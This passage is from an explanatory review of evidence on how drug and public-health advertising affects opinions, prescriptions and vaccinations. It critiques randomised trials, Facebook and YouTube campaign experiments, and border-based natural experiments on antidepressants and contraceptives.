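Eisenberg and colleagues describe the effect on medication-related intentions as large, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Most of the change came from people who moved out of the "very unlikely" category, and very few became keen to switch. The study also tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they could not claim significance as confidently after correcting for this.

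This study found no sign that drug advertising discourages people from changing their habits, as critics worry it does by suggesting that a pill will do instead. Viewers of the drug commercials were more likely to agree strongly that exercise (by 5 points) and healthy eating (by 8 points) are important, but they did not report stronger intentions to do either. An earlier randomised experiment, *Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements Can Paradoxically Increase Intentions to Adopt Lifestyle Changes*, did find stronger intentions, but its control group watched no video, so the two studies did not make the same comparison.

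Eisenberg and colleagues measured participants' stated intention to take medication as directed, but had no pharmacy records or other data on what they did later. They note that the link between intentions and behaviour can be weak in health care. Someone who means to look up a drug may forget by the evening, or be put off by the cost. A person who has just watched five commercials in a paid survey may also guess what the questions are about and answer accordingly.

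The control group had also seen drug advertising before the experiment, as American adults have for decades, so the experiment estimated the effect of five more minutes. If the main effect of advertising builds up over years of repetition, both groups had already received most of it.

### A first exposure in Italy

Italy bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, so researchers can study people there who have seen little of it. Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi (2023), in *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*, randomised 180 adults to watch an American commercial for the antidepressant Rexulti with added Italian subtitles, read an information sheet on depression based on World Health Organization material, or do both. They recruited participants through personal contacts and social media. The sample was young and highly educated, and nearly three-quarters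 were women.

| Average score | Sheet only | Commercial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of symptoms and prevalence (out of 2) | 1.70 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| Knowledge of treatments (out of 2) | 1.91 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Knowledge of side effects (out of 3) | 1.01 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| General depression literacy (out of 22) | 13.67 | 11.93 | 14.19 |

People who saw only the commercial knew more about side effects than people who read only the sheet, but less about everything else. The side-effect result is unsurprising because the researchers wrote those questions from the commercial. It still shows that viewers take in some of the risk information, even when the narrator reads it quickly.

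The experiment also measured empowerment, meaning how confident people felt about managing depression, getting an antidepressant and deciding whether to seek help. The three groups did not differ significantly in empowerment, although supporters of advertising often say that it empowers patients. The measure was new and may not have suited the purpose. Some questions asked people how ready they felt to face depression, and the researchers concede that the answers may have little to do with how a depressed person feels.

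Schulz and colleagues conclude that lifting the ban would not bring the promised gain in knowledge, and they write that literacy declined after people watched the commercial. Their design cannot show a decline, because they did not test anyone beforehand and had no group that received neither the commercial nor the sheet. They left out such a group because, they argue, hardly anyone has no information at all. The lower literacy score of the commercial-only group may therefore mean that the commercial confused people, or only that people learned more from the sheet. A government considering whether to lift a ban needs the missing comparison between people who saw the commercial and people who received nothing.

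### From a video to a treatment decision

One trial followed real patients from a viewing session to a doctor's appointment. In *Patient Engagement Programs for Recognition and Initial Treatment of Depression*, Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2013) enrolled 867 patients of 135 clinicians in northern California. None of the patients was taking an antidepressant for depression. In the hour before the appointment, each patient received one of three programmes on a tablet computer. The first was a three-minute video about depression that encouraged patients to tell the doctor about their symptoms and suggested how to start. The researchers had made it with a marketing firm, in versions for men and women and for different incomes. The second programme was interactive and adapted its advice to the patient's answers. The control group watched a video about sleep.

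Among the 559 patients with symptoms of depression, 18% of those who watched the depression video received a recommendation for an antidepressant or a referral to a specialist, compared with 16% of the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 1.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.7 to 8.9). Among those who used the interactive programme, the figure was 26%, an adjusted difference of 9.9 points from the control group (1.6 to 18.2). Neither the video nor the programme improved patients' mental health 12 weeks later.

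The video named no drug, so the trial did not test a commercial. But the video had advantages that commercials lack. Its viewers were about to see a doctor, many had symptoms, and a researcher was present while they watched. Its estimated effect on treatment was still a small fraction of the 22 to 45 points by which a scripted request raised prescribing, most likely because most viewers did not make a clear request. The large effect of requests therefore does not reliably predict the effect of messages that encourage them.

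### Combining the steps: an illustration

We can put the effect of a request in proportion by multiplying it by the number of additional people who make one. If an advertisement changes only whether patients ask for the brand, then

change in prescribing rate = change in the share who ask × difference in prescribing between those who ask and those who do not.

None of these trials measured how much a drug commercial raises the share of patients who ask for the drug, so the following example assumes a figure. Suppose 2% of patients with major depression ask for Paxil without a campaign and 5% do with one. Multiplying that three-point rise by the 22-point increase in prescribing that Kravitz found gives 0.66 points, or about 7 more prescriptions per 1,000 visits. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumptions and for adjustment disorder.

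| Assumed rise in the share who ask for the brand | Extra prescriptions per 1,000 visits, major depression | Extra prescriptions per 1,000 visits, adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2 | 5 |
| 3 points | 7 | 14 |
| 10 points | 22 | 45 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Paxil's advertising did. Even if the three-point rise were known exactly, the confidence interval for the effect of a request would be consistent with anywhere from 1 to 12 extra prescriptions per 1,000 depressed patients. Patients ask for any specific medicine in about 10% of visits, according to NEJM Clinician, so a ten-point rise for a single brand would be extraordinary.

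The result also depends on the assumption that these patients would otherwise have asked for nothing. If the commercial instead leads people who would have asked for "a medicine" to name Paxil, the relevant difference in major depression is 53% minus 76%, and the same three-point rise means 7 *fewer* prescriptions per 1,000 visits.

New visits have the opposite effect. Suppose the campaign sends ten more people with depression to a doctor and all of them ask for Paxil. About five would get a prescription, and none would have got one without the visit. The formula leaves these people out because it holds the number of visits fixed. It also doesn't cover what happens after the prescription, including whether patients take the drug.

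In the main example, the campaign raises the prescribing rate for depressed patients from 31.4% to 32.1%. A trial that randomised the advertising itself would need about 78,000 visits by depressed patients in each arm to detect that rise. Kravitz and colleagues needed only about 50 visits per group, because every patient assigned to make a request did so.

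## Trials that randomise who sees a health advertisement

Researchers have run large trials that randomise the advertising itself, mostly for public-health campaigns. A social media company can show a message for one or two cents per person. Its software already chooses who sees which advertisement, so adding a random step is easy, though finding out what people do afterwards is harder.

### Randomising people or places

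As in the Facebook trials described earlier, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, randomises individual users, but it usually measures the outcomes of health campaigns with a survey. Meta may send users a question between 4 and 48 hours after they get the advertisement or, if they are in the control group, would have got it. The campaign's estimated effect is the difference between the test and control groups' answers.

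*Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) describes a small flaw in this design. In the test group, Meta surveys only people who had the advertisement on their screen. In the control group, it surveys anyone who would have been sent the advertisement, including people who would have scrolled past too fast to see it. Meta adjusts for how active users are, and the groups look similar on the recorded characteristics, but random assignment alone no longer determines who is in each surveyed group.

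Researchers can also randomise individuals. *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* reports a trial in Nigeria in which researchers recruited Facebook users, surveyed them, randomly assigned them to study arms and surveyed them again a month later. Unlike people who come across an ordinary advertisement, these participants knew they were in a study.

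Both designs usually rely on surveys, because privacy and legal rules stop advertisers from recording on the platform whether a user has been vaccinated. To use official records instead, researchers randomise places, show the advertisement only in the chosen counties or postal areas, and compare public statistics across areas. *Impact of behavioral insights-informed social media campaigns on HPV vaccination in Bangladesh* used circles with a one-kilometre radius around randomly chosen schools. This design avoids relying on what people say, but many residents never see the advertisement, which dilutes the measured effect, and places also differ for many other reasons.

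### Opinions measured by survey

Athey and colleagues pooled 819 of Meta's experiments on COVID-19 vaccine advertising from December 2020 to November 2021. The campaigns, run by 174 health organisations, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta. The sample included nearly every relevant experiment on Meta's platforms, successful or not, so publication bias is not a concern.

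Meta limits how many people it surveys, and the average experiment had only 1,861 answers. An experiment of that size has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so it can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. Of the 819 experiments, 99 were significant at the 10% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 82. A health agency that expanded every campaign with a significant result would often expand campaigns that had no effect.

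Pooling makes a much smaller effect detectable. Athey and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise experiments:

pooled effect = Σ(effectᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

SEᵢ is the standard error of experiment i. If all 819 were equally precise, the standard error of the pooled effect would be 2.3/√819, or 0.08 points, which matches the published figure. The advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 points, from a baseline of 55.7%. Applying this increase to everyone the campaigns reached gives 11.6 million more people with favourable answers, at $3.41 each.

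The effect depended on the question.

| Survey question | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error | Cost per person influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how to get a vaccine | 1.23 | 0.25 | $0.77 |
| People whose opinion they value would approve | 0.81 | 0.24 | $1.00 |
| Thinks the vaccine is safe | 0.62 | 0.16 | $3.20 |
| Thinks it is effective | 0.45 | 0.29 | $2.43 |
| Thinks it is important | 0.43 | 0.12 | $2.41 |
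| Trusts the advertiser on vaccines | 0.12 | 0.27 | $11.79 |
| Is willing to be vaccinated | 0.10 | 0.42 | $17.14 |

The advertisements had their largest effect on whether people knew where to get vaccinated. Willingness to get vaccinated is the closest of these outcomes to vaccination itself, and the estimated effect on it is near zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.9 points. Only 40 of the experiments measured willingness.

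Athey and colleagues did not observe vaccinations in the trials, but they estimate that each additional one cost $5.68. Across US counties, each additional favourable answer went with about 0.6 additional vaccinations, so they divided the cost per additional favourable answer, $3.41, by 0.6. This assumes that each answer changed by an advertisement also leads to about 0.6 vaccinations. But counties with more favourable answers also differ in politics, age and access to clinics, and someone who has just learned where the clinic is may not want to go. Dividing the cost for willingness by 0.6 instead gives about $29 per vaccination, and that estimate is also consistent with the advertisements causing no vaccinations.

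### Vaccinations in official records

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, used vaccination records to measure the effect of a YouTube advertisement. They made a 27-second video from news clips of Donald Trump recommending the COVID-19 vaccine, and paid about $99,000 to run it in October 2021. Among US counties where no more than half the population was fully vaccinated, they randomly assigned 1,083 to receive the advertisement and 1,085 to receive none. About 6 million people saw it, twice each on average. Viewers could skip it after five seconds, and only 12% of showings ran to the end.

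The researchers compared the growth in first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the two groups of counties. They estimate that the campaign added 103 vaccinations in the average treated county (standard error 79), or 104,000 in total, at about $1 each. They used a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase, because they considered the advertisement very unlikely to discourage anyone from getting vaccinated. This gave a p-value of 0.097. A conventional two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.19 and a 95% interval from 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. Even at the lower limit of the researchers' 90% interval, each vaccination would have cost $58.80.

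The result also depends on the researchers' choice of model. Their main analysis allows vaccinations to grow at different rates in large and small counties, an adjustment they added to their registered plan after the campaign. They also used larger standard errors than planned, which made the analysis more cautious. When they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the result was not significant even by the one-tailed test.

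The estimate is also surprisingly large. If 104,000 of 6 million viewers got vaccinated because of the advertisement, it persuaded 1.7% of them. In Athey and colleagues' data, the upper limit for the effect on willingness was 0.9%. Trump's endorsement may have been unusually persuasive to this audience, since 40% of unvaccinated Republicans in the researchers' survey had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine. Still, the lower end of the interval is more plausible than the middle.

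In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, Ho, Breza and colleagues tested a larger campaign a few months later and found no effect. They ran Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses answered common doubts about the vaccine. They randomised 1,397 US counties and nearly 1,300 areas of France, and reached 29 million people. Some versions asked viewers to share information with friends or to get influential friends to promote vaccination. Between 45% and 52% of users watched for at least three seconds, which is high for Facebook. But only 0.6% of US users clicked through to the website, and five people in the United States signed up as "vaccine ambassadors".

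In the US counties where the videos addressed viewers directly, new first doses during the campaign were 2.3% lower than in the control counties (95% interval from 10% lower to 5.5% higher). In the control counties, the share of the population with a first dose rose by 2.34 percentage points over the same weeks, so the upper limit of the interval is equivalent to an additional 0.13 points. Ho and colleagues suggest that by the winter of 2021–22 most people who were still unvaccinated had firmly made up their minds.

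They describe the effects they can rule out as very small. Such effects would barely change a county's vaccination rate, but advertising is cheap enough that they could still be worth paying for. Larsen's campaign cost 1.6 cents per viewer. At that price, 1.3 additional vaccinations per 1,000 viewers would cost about $13 each, well below the $49 to $68 that studies cited by Athey and colleagues estimate for Ohio's vaccine lottery.

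Facebook campaigns by UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, reached 110 million people in Ukraine, India and Pakistan and received 2.9 million clicks. In Ukraine, half of the 24 provinces received five weeks of advertising and the other half received ten. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports that the campaign did not affect vaccination coverage there. But the trial had only 24 provinces, so it could have missed a modest effect.

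### Holiday travel and infections

Advertising has changed recorded behaviour when it asked for something easier. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) tested 20-second Facebook videos in which doctors and nurses urged people to stay at home. The videos ran before Thanksgiving 2020, reaching 12 million people, and before Christmas, reaching 23 million. Many of the same researchers later ran the vaccination trial that found no effect.

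The researchers randomised in two stages because Facebook publishes travel data from its users' phones by county, while 13 states published infections by zip code, a smaller area. They first randomly assigned 820 counties to a high-intensity or a low-intensity campaign. They then ran the videos in a random three-quarters of the zip codes in high-intensity counties and a random quarter of those in low-intensity counties. This let them compare travel between counties and infections between zip codes.

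| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in the three days before the holiday | −1.0 percentage points | −1.6 to −0.4 |
| Share of people leaving home on the holiday | 0.0 points | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Recorded infections in the two weeks starting five days after the holiday | −3.5% | −6.2% to −0.7% |

The share of zip codes covered by the advertising differed by only 50 percentage points between the two groups of counties. If the effect is proportional to coverage, advertising in every zip code would have reduced travel by about 2 points compared with advertising in none.

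The fall in infections is harder to explain, because people were just as likely to leave home on the holiday itself. They may have stayed closer to home or worn masks, which was also part of the Thanksgiving video's message. The campaign could also have changed how many people got tested, which would change recorded infections without changing real ones. But the treated and control zip codes did not differ significantly before the campaign, and the later difference was concentrated in the two weeks when holiday infections should appear, which supports a real effect.

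These data show how far the average user travelled and how many infections an area recorded, but not how many people changed their plans, so we can't calculate a cost per person influenced from them.

### Clicks and searches

Search engines can record what people search for after seeing an advertisement, without surveying them. *The effectiveness of public health advertisements to promote health* (Yom-Tov, Shembekar and colleagues, 2018) tested ten text advertisements on Bing, with titles such as "Chores: The New Workout". The trial targeted people who had searched for terms such as "diet pill" or "BMI". Of those who saw an advertisement, 48% later searched for weight-related terms, compared with 32% of the control group. An earlier Bing trial, *Web-Based Antismoking Advertising to Promote Smoking Cessation*, used the same method to study searches for ways to quit smoking.

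A 16-point effect would be extraordinary for a line of text that about 1% of these users clicked on, and the groups were not comparable. The researchers compared 2,996 people who had seen an advertisement with 505,693 controls who had only made a qualifying search. People who search more are more likely to be shown an advertisement, the activity bias described earlier. The researchers first reported that the groups did not differ significantly in age or sex, but withdrew that statement in an *Author Correction* (2018).

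The published regression implies a more serious difference, which is that more of the exposed group had already searched for weight-related terms in the month before the trial. Among people who had not, 30% of the exposed group and 15% of the controls did so afterwards. Among people who had, the regression implies that 62% of the exposed group and 68% of the controls did so again. For these figures to average to the overall rates of 48% and 32%, about 56% of the exposed group must have made such searches before the trial, compared with 32% of the controls. The advertisements cannot have caused that difference, because the searches came first. If both groups had the controls' mix of earlier searchers, the effect would be about 8 points instead of 16, and even that might reflect other differences between the groups.

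Bids were capped at $1 per click, and the advertisements received 1,024 clicks from 265,000 showings. If the 8-percentage-point effect applied to every showing, each additional searcher cost at most about 5 cents. But searching for "lose weight" is only a very early step towards losing weight, and the trial did not measure whether anyone ate differently or exercised more.

A more recent field experiment, *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), also shows that people can click on a health advertisement without doing what it asks. The researchers advertised on X, formerly Twitter, to people who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements asked them to follow either the CDC or a health influencer, using either a neutral message or one that appealed to independence. The CDC advertisement that appealed to independence got significantly more clicks than the other three,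 but so few people went on to follow the suggested account that the researchers judged the method not cost-effective.

### When self-reports and records disagree

The estimates generally become smaller or less certain as the outcome moves from opinions to recorded behaviour.

| Trial | Outcome | Source of data | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athey and colleagues | Favourable answer on vaccines | Survey | +0.55 points | 0.4 to 0.7 |
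| Athey and colleagues | Willing to be vaccinated | Survey | +0.10 points | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Larsen and colleagues | First doses per county | Records | +103 | −52 to 257 |
| Ho and colleagues, United States, direct messages | New first doses | Records | −2.3% | −10% to 5.5% |

This could happen even if people answer surveys honestly, because the trials used different messages at different times and a change of opinion need not lead to a vaccination. Comparing surveys and records from the same campaign is more informative.

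In a malaria campaign in India, researchers randomly chose 40 of 80 districts to receive Facebook advertisements that encouraged people to sleep under mosquito nets and seek treatment quickly for a fever. An earlier version of *Can Facebook Ads prevent Malaria?* emphasised people in solid dwellings, where the risk of malaria is lower. In that group, net use rose by 11% and self-reported malaria fell by 44%. Health records for urban areas showed a fall of 6.2 cases a month per million people. Among all net owners, net use rose by 4.5%, according to Columbia Business School.

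In a newer version, Donati, Rao and colleagues report small and insignificant average effects on protective behaviour and self-reported malaria, and no detectable effect on overall recorded cases. The survey and recorded results are therefore consistent for the whole sample, and the 44% figure came from a subgroup. Readers should check whether a large self-reported effect applies to everyone in the trial and whether records confirm it.

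New trials still often begin with surveys. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, published in 2026, analyses five of Meta's randomised tests and measures attitudes to vaccines but not vaccination. *Using Facebook to Improve Participation in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a protocol from the same year, describes a trial that randomises postal areas in Ontario. The researchers will measure engagement and intentions first, and plan to use health records later to see whether people were screened.

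### The missing trials of branded drugs

Nearly all of these campaigns promoted free services or changes in habits. Someone persuaded to get a COVID-19 vaccine could usually go to a pharmacy and have it that day, whereas someone persuaded by a drug commercial needs a doctor's agreement and often an insurer's, which would make drug advertising less effective. On the other hand, many people still unvaccinated in late 2021 had already decided against the vaccine, while a drug commercial may reach people who don't know their condition is treatable. Drug companies also advertise for years rather than weeks. We therefore cannot tell from the vaccine trials whether a drug commercial would have a larger or smaller effect.

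No published trial appears to have randomised exposure to a branded drug advertisement and then measured prescriptions. Eisenberg and colleagues, described earlier, randomised real commercials but measured intentions. In *Advertisements impact the physiological efficacy of a branded drug* (2013), participants watched a film interrupted by advertisements for either the allergy drug Claritin or its competitor Zyrtec, and the researchers then measured Claritin's physical effect. Among people without common allergies, Claritin worked better after its own advertisements than after Zyrtec's. This suggests that advertising can strengthen a drug's placebo effect, but it does not show whether more people would take the drug. *Assessing the Impact of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising (DTCA) on Consumer Behavior*, the registry entry for a randomised experiment that began in 2021, still described the causal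 impact of drug advertising as unclear.

Companies could run such trials as *holdout tests*, in which they withhold a campaign from a random group and compare that group's later purchases with everyone else's. Yom-Tov and colleagues write that large technology companies run tens of thousands of randomised trials on their users each year and always keep the results to themselves. Even the health organisations in Athey and colleagues' data remain anonymous under a promise of confidentiality.

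Drug companies have good reasons to keep their results private too. Competitors could learn from a published holdout test which messages and audiences are worth paying for. A finding of no effect would embarrass the marketing department and the agency that sold the campaign, while a large effect would give critics evidence that advertising drives prescriptions. Measuring prescriptions also requires linking the advertisements a person saw to their pharmacy records, which raises privacy problems that an opinion survey does not. When a company does publish a holdout test, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many others it ran, because it has little reason to publicise the failures.

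## Natural experiments at language and television market borders

No published trial has randomised a branded drug's advertising and counted prescriptions, so the best evidence comes from natural experiments. In these, something unrelated to demand for a drug, such as the language in which people watch television or the local stations they receive, affects how much of its advertising they see. If two neighbouring populations are similar but one sees more commercials for a drug, the other shows roughly what would have happened without the extra commercials.

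### US commercials in Canada

Canada bans advertisements that give both a drug's brand name and its use, but Canadians who watch American channels see them anyway. In the mid-2000s, about 30% of the television that English-speaking Canadians watched was foreign, mostly American, compared with under 5% for French speakers. *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising* (Law, Majumdar and Soumerai, 2008) used this difference to compare the eight mainly English-speaking provinces with Quebec.

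The researchers looked for drugs whose US advertising campaign started between 2003 and 2005, that Canada had approved before the campaign began, and that had no branded television advertising in Canada. Three drugs qualified. The researchers estimated monthly prescriptions from January 2002 to December 2006 using records from about 2,700 pharmacies, roughly a third of Canada's community pharmacies.

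They then subtracted Quebec's prescribing rate from the rate in the English-speaking provinces and ran an *interrupted time series* analysis on the difference. This method fits a trend line to the months before an event and tests whether the line jumps or changes slope afterwards:

difference in month t = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × (1 if the campaign has begun, otherwise 0) + b₃ × (months since it began) + error

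Here b₂ is the jump and b₃ is the change in slope. Subtracting one region from the other removes anything that affects both equally, and b₀ and b₁ account for any existing gap or steady drift between them. The table shows the jump for each drug.

| Drug | Used for | US campaign began | US advertising to 2006 | Jump in monthly prescriptions per 10,000 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
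| Etanercept (Enbrel) | Rheumatoid arthritis | January 2003 | $194 million | −0.18 | −0.39 to 0.04 |
| Mometasone (Nasonex) | Nasal allergies | December 2004 | $235 million | −3.61 | −10.51 to 3.29 |
| Tegaserod (Zelnorm) | Irritable bowel syndrome with constipation, in women | August 2003 | $314 million | +0.56 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

Only tegaserod's use rose, by 42% in the first month, or 560 extra prescriptions a month in a population of 10 million. Within two years the two regions had almost identical prescribing rates again, although the advertising continued. The trend in use over time did not change significantly for any of the drugs.

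Tegaserod was the only drug Canada had approved for its condition, so a patient who asked about it was less likely to be prescribed a competing drug. Etanercept patients need a referral to a specialist, and some may drop out at that step. Tegaserod's use may have fallen back because the drug did not work very well, since about 17 patients have to take it for one to improve. It later left the market in both countries over concerns about cardiac side effects, so in this case advertising increased the use of a drug that regulators came to consider unsafe.

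Law and colleagues also looked at Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Tegaserod prescriptions there were 56% above the earlier trend in the first quarter of the campaign. Americans see more of these commercials than Canadians do, so a larger effect than in Canada is plausible. But this analysis had no control group, and tegaserod use was already growing faster in Medicaid than in Canada.

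One weakness of the tegaserod result is the choice of start date. The company began advertising in February 2003, with no detectable effect, and the researchers treated those months as part of the period before the campaign. They measured the jump from August, when a more memorable campaign began, with messages written on actresses' stomachs. Choosing the better of two start dates makes a false positive more likely, but the jump is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other weakness is that Quebec was the only control province, so any change there in August 2003 could look like an effect of advertising elsewhere. The researchers found no change at that time in sales visits to doctors, free samples or provincial drug coverage.

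The null result for etanercept is more informative than the one for mometasone. Mometasone's interval extends to 3.29 extra prescriptions per 10,000 people, almost six times tegaserod's increase, so advertising could have brought in many new users without the study detecting it. Etanercept's interval rules out an immediate rise of more than 0.04 per 10,000. English-speaking Canadians saw only some of the advertising that Americans saw, so a campaign that had no effect in Canada may still have had one in the United States.

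### How the border design works

American television provides many more comparisons. The country has 210 media markets, each a group of counties that receive the same local stations, usually from a nearby city. Cable and satellite companies generally cannot carry local stations from another market. Drug companies buy most of their airtime nationally but add local airtime in some markets, so people who live a few miles apart can see different amounts of advertising.

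In *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, Shapiro (2018) used these borders to study antidepressants. The data covered 153 borders from 1997 to 2003, and combined monthly prescriptions by a random 5% of the doctors who prescribe antidepressants with advertising spending in the 101 largest markets. The border between the Cleveland and Columbus markets in Ohio illustrates the method.

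1. Keep only the counties that touch the border, five on each side, and leave out the rest of both markets.
2. For each drug and month, add up the prescriptions on each side.
3. Remove any lasting difference between the sides. Doctors on the Cleveland side may always prescribe more Zoloft, whatever the advertising.
4. Remove whatever the two sides have in common in each quarter, such as a cold winter, a national campaign or the arrival of a cheap generic.
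5. Test whether a side has more prescriptions than usual when it gets more advertising than usual.

Steps 3 and 4 use *fixed effects*, which are separate constants that the regression estimates for each side of a border and for each border in each quarter. The full model is

log(prescriptions) = λ × log(last month's prescriptions) + effect of advertising + constant for this drug, border and quarter + constant for this drug, border and side + error

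where λ measures how much of a change carries over into the next month. Apart from this carry-over, the method is a form of *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose Zoloft's maker increases its advertising only in Cleveland. If Zoloft prescriptions then rise by 7% on the Cleveland side of the border and 4% on the Columbus side, we would attribute about 3% to the advertising.

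The difference in advertising at the border is close to accidental because companies set local advertising for a whole market, and border counties are only a small part of each market. Suppose a large employer in Cleveland lays off workers, more people there become depressed, and drug companies respond with more commercials. Comparing the two cities would wrongly attribute the extra prescriptions to the commercials. But people on both sides of the border live about equally far from Cleveland and are about equally likely to have lost a job there. The same reasoning applies if a company advertises more wherever it sold more last month, because border counties contribute little to those sales.

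### A larger market, and more sales for rivals

Four antidepressant brands advertised on television in this period: Paxil, Prozac, Wellbutrin and Zoloft. Shapiro's estimates imply that the first dollar of monthly advertising per 100 residents raised a brand's prescriptions that month by about 2.2% if the brand spent it and by about 1.6% if a rival did. Rivals therefore gained prescriptions from a brand's advertising rather than losing them.

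Shapiro then modelled the choice in stages: whether to take any antidepressant, which type, and which brand. In this model, a 10% increase in Zoloft's advertising raised Zoloft's prescriptions by 0.27% and those of the other advertised brands by 0.10% to 0.13%. In January 2002, an extra dollar of Zoloft advertising per 100 people would have produced about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions that month, but only about 20,000 of them would have been for Zoloft. Zoloft's share of the extra prescriptions then fell further, because the effect on brand choice shrank by 90% within two months, while the effect on the size of the market took six months to shrink that much.

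This fits the trial in which actors asked doctors for Paxil and often received a different antidepressant. Viewers may also remember a commercial about depression but forget the brand, or try one drug, dislike the side effects and switch. Prescription totals for groups of counties cannot show which of these explanations matters most.

Because rivals get part of the benefit, each company has a reason to advertise less and rely on the others. Companies showed a slight tendency to do so, spending about three cents less in a market for each extra dollar per 100 people that rivals spent there. Shapiro also simulated a joint campaign by all the makers of antidepressants. Together, they would advertise four times as much as when they compete and increase the number of users by 18%. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that competing companies take full advantage of one another's advertising.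 The simulated campaign also involves much more advertising than was observed in the data.

Shapiro repeated the analysis without the border design, which shows how much the method affects the results. In the table, the total effect is the first month's effect divided by 1 − λ, to include the effects that carry over into later months. The numbers are coefficients on the logarithm of advertising, so the meaningful comparisons are within each column.

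| Method | Taking any antidepressant: first month | Taking any antidepressant: total | Choice of brand: first month | Choice of brand: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole markets, no fixed effects | 0.012 | 0.37 | 0.065 | 1.67 |
| Whole markets, fixed effects | 0.045 | 0.16 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Border counties, fixed effects | 0.050 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

An analyst who used no fixed effects would conclude that advertising mostly takes customers from competitors, and would overstate its total effect on brand choice more than fortyfold. Adding fixed effects corrects most of this bias. Restricting the data to border counties hardly changes the estimated effect on market size, which suggests that local targeting did not bias that estimate much. The border restriction matters more for estimating how long the effect on brand choice lasts.

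### New antidepressant patients

A rise in total prescriptions does not show how many people started treatment, because existing patients may have refilled more often. Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness or Waste*, applied the border design to individual insurance records from people with employer coverage, which made it possible to count new prescriptions. A 10% increase in antidepressant advertising raised new prescriptions by 0.3%. If 10,000 people would have started an antidepressant anyway, 10% more advertising would add about 30.

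Advertising had no detectable effect on drug prices, the share of generics or switching between drugs, which is evidence against the claim that these commercials mainly move patients to more expensive brands. The study also examined adherence and absence from work. It did not cover people without jobs or insurance. Shapiro notes in the *Online Appendix* that this gap would be a particular problem if advertisements are more likely to mislead these people.

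Using only border counties discards most of the data, but it can still make an estimate more precise. Shapiro explains in a 2018 research brief, also titled *Promoting Wellness or Waste*, that weather and local job markets affect both sides of a border, so comparing neighbouring counties removes much of the noise they cause. In one analysis of absence from work, the border sample had a fifth as many observations as the full sample, but half the standard error.

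### Contraceptives

Advertising might have a larger effect on contraceptives than on antidepressants, because contraceptives don't require a doctor's diagnosis and women usually choose the method themselves. *Direct-to-Consumer Advertisement and Prescription Contraceptive Choices* (Dos Santos, 2025), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, tested this with Shapiro's design. It compared 888 counties along 169 borders, using a large US insurer's claims for women aged 15 to 44 from 2007 to 2018.

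The study separated short-term methods, such as pills, patches and vaginal rings, from long-acting reversible contraceptives (LARCs), which are implants and intrauterine devices. The table shows the estimated effect of a 10% increase in the number of local commercials for short-term methods. In the first row, these are the product's own commercials, and in the other rows, they are for other short-term products.

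| Claims for | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised product | +2.7% | 0.8% to 4.6% |
| Other short-term products | +1.8% | 1.3% to 2.2% |
| Generic short-term products only | +1.8% | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| LARCs | −1.3% | −2.3% to −0.2% |
| Permanent methods (sterilisation) | 0.0% | −1.0% to 1.1% |

As with antidepressants, advertising one product helped similar ones, including generics that nobody advertised. But it also reduced the use of LARCs, so some women moved to a less effective method. About 9% of women who rely on the pill become pregnant unintentionally in the first year, compared with less than 1% of those who use a LARC. Dos Santos points out that the pill may still suit these women better, because cost, health and lifestyle also matter. LARCs made up less than 1% of the claims, so the number of women who switched was probably small.

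The estimated effect on the advertised product is about ten times as large as Zoloft's. Women's greater freedom to choose may be part of the reason, but the percentages are also less exact than they look. Each observation is one product on one side of one border in one month, and with about 160 kinds of pill, many observations must contain few claims or none. Since zero has no logarithm, the model adds one to every count, which makes a rise from no claims to one equal to a rise from one to three. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

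Dos Santos also reports that a product's own advertising had a significant effect only among the oldest women, aged about 35 to 44. But the estimates for the three age groups are too close together to show that older women respond more. The estimated effect of a 10% increase in advertising is 1.1% for the youngest group, 0.7% for the middle group and 1.6% for the oldest, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points.

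Commercials for long-acting reversible contraceptives (LARCs) had no detectable effect on their use, even after August 2012, when the Affordable Care Act began requiring most private insurers to cover contraceptives without charge. After that change, a 10% increase in advertising for Essure, a permanent method, was associated with 0.08% more LARC claims than before, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

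### What could break the border design

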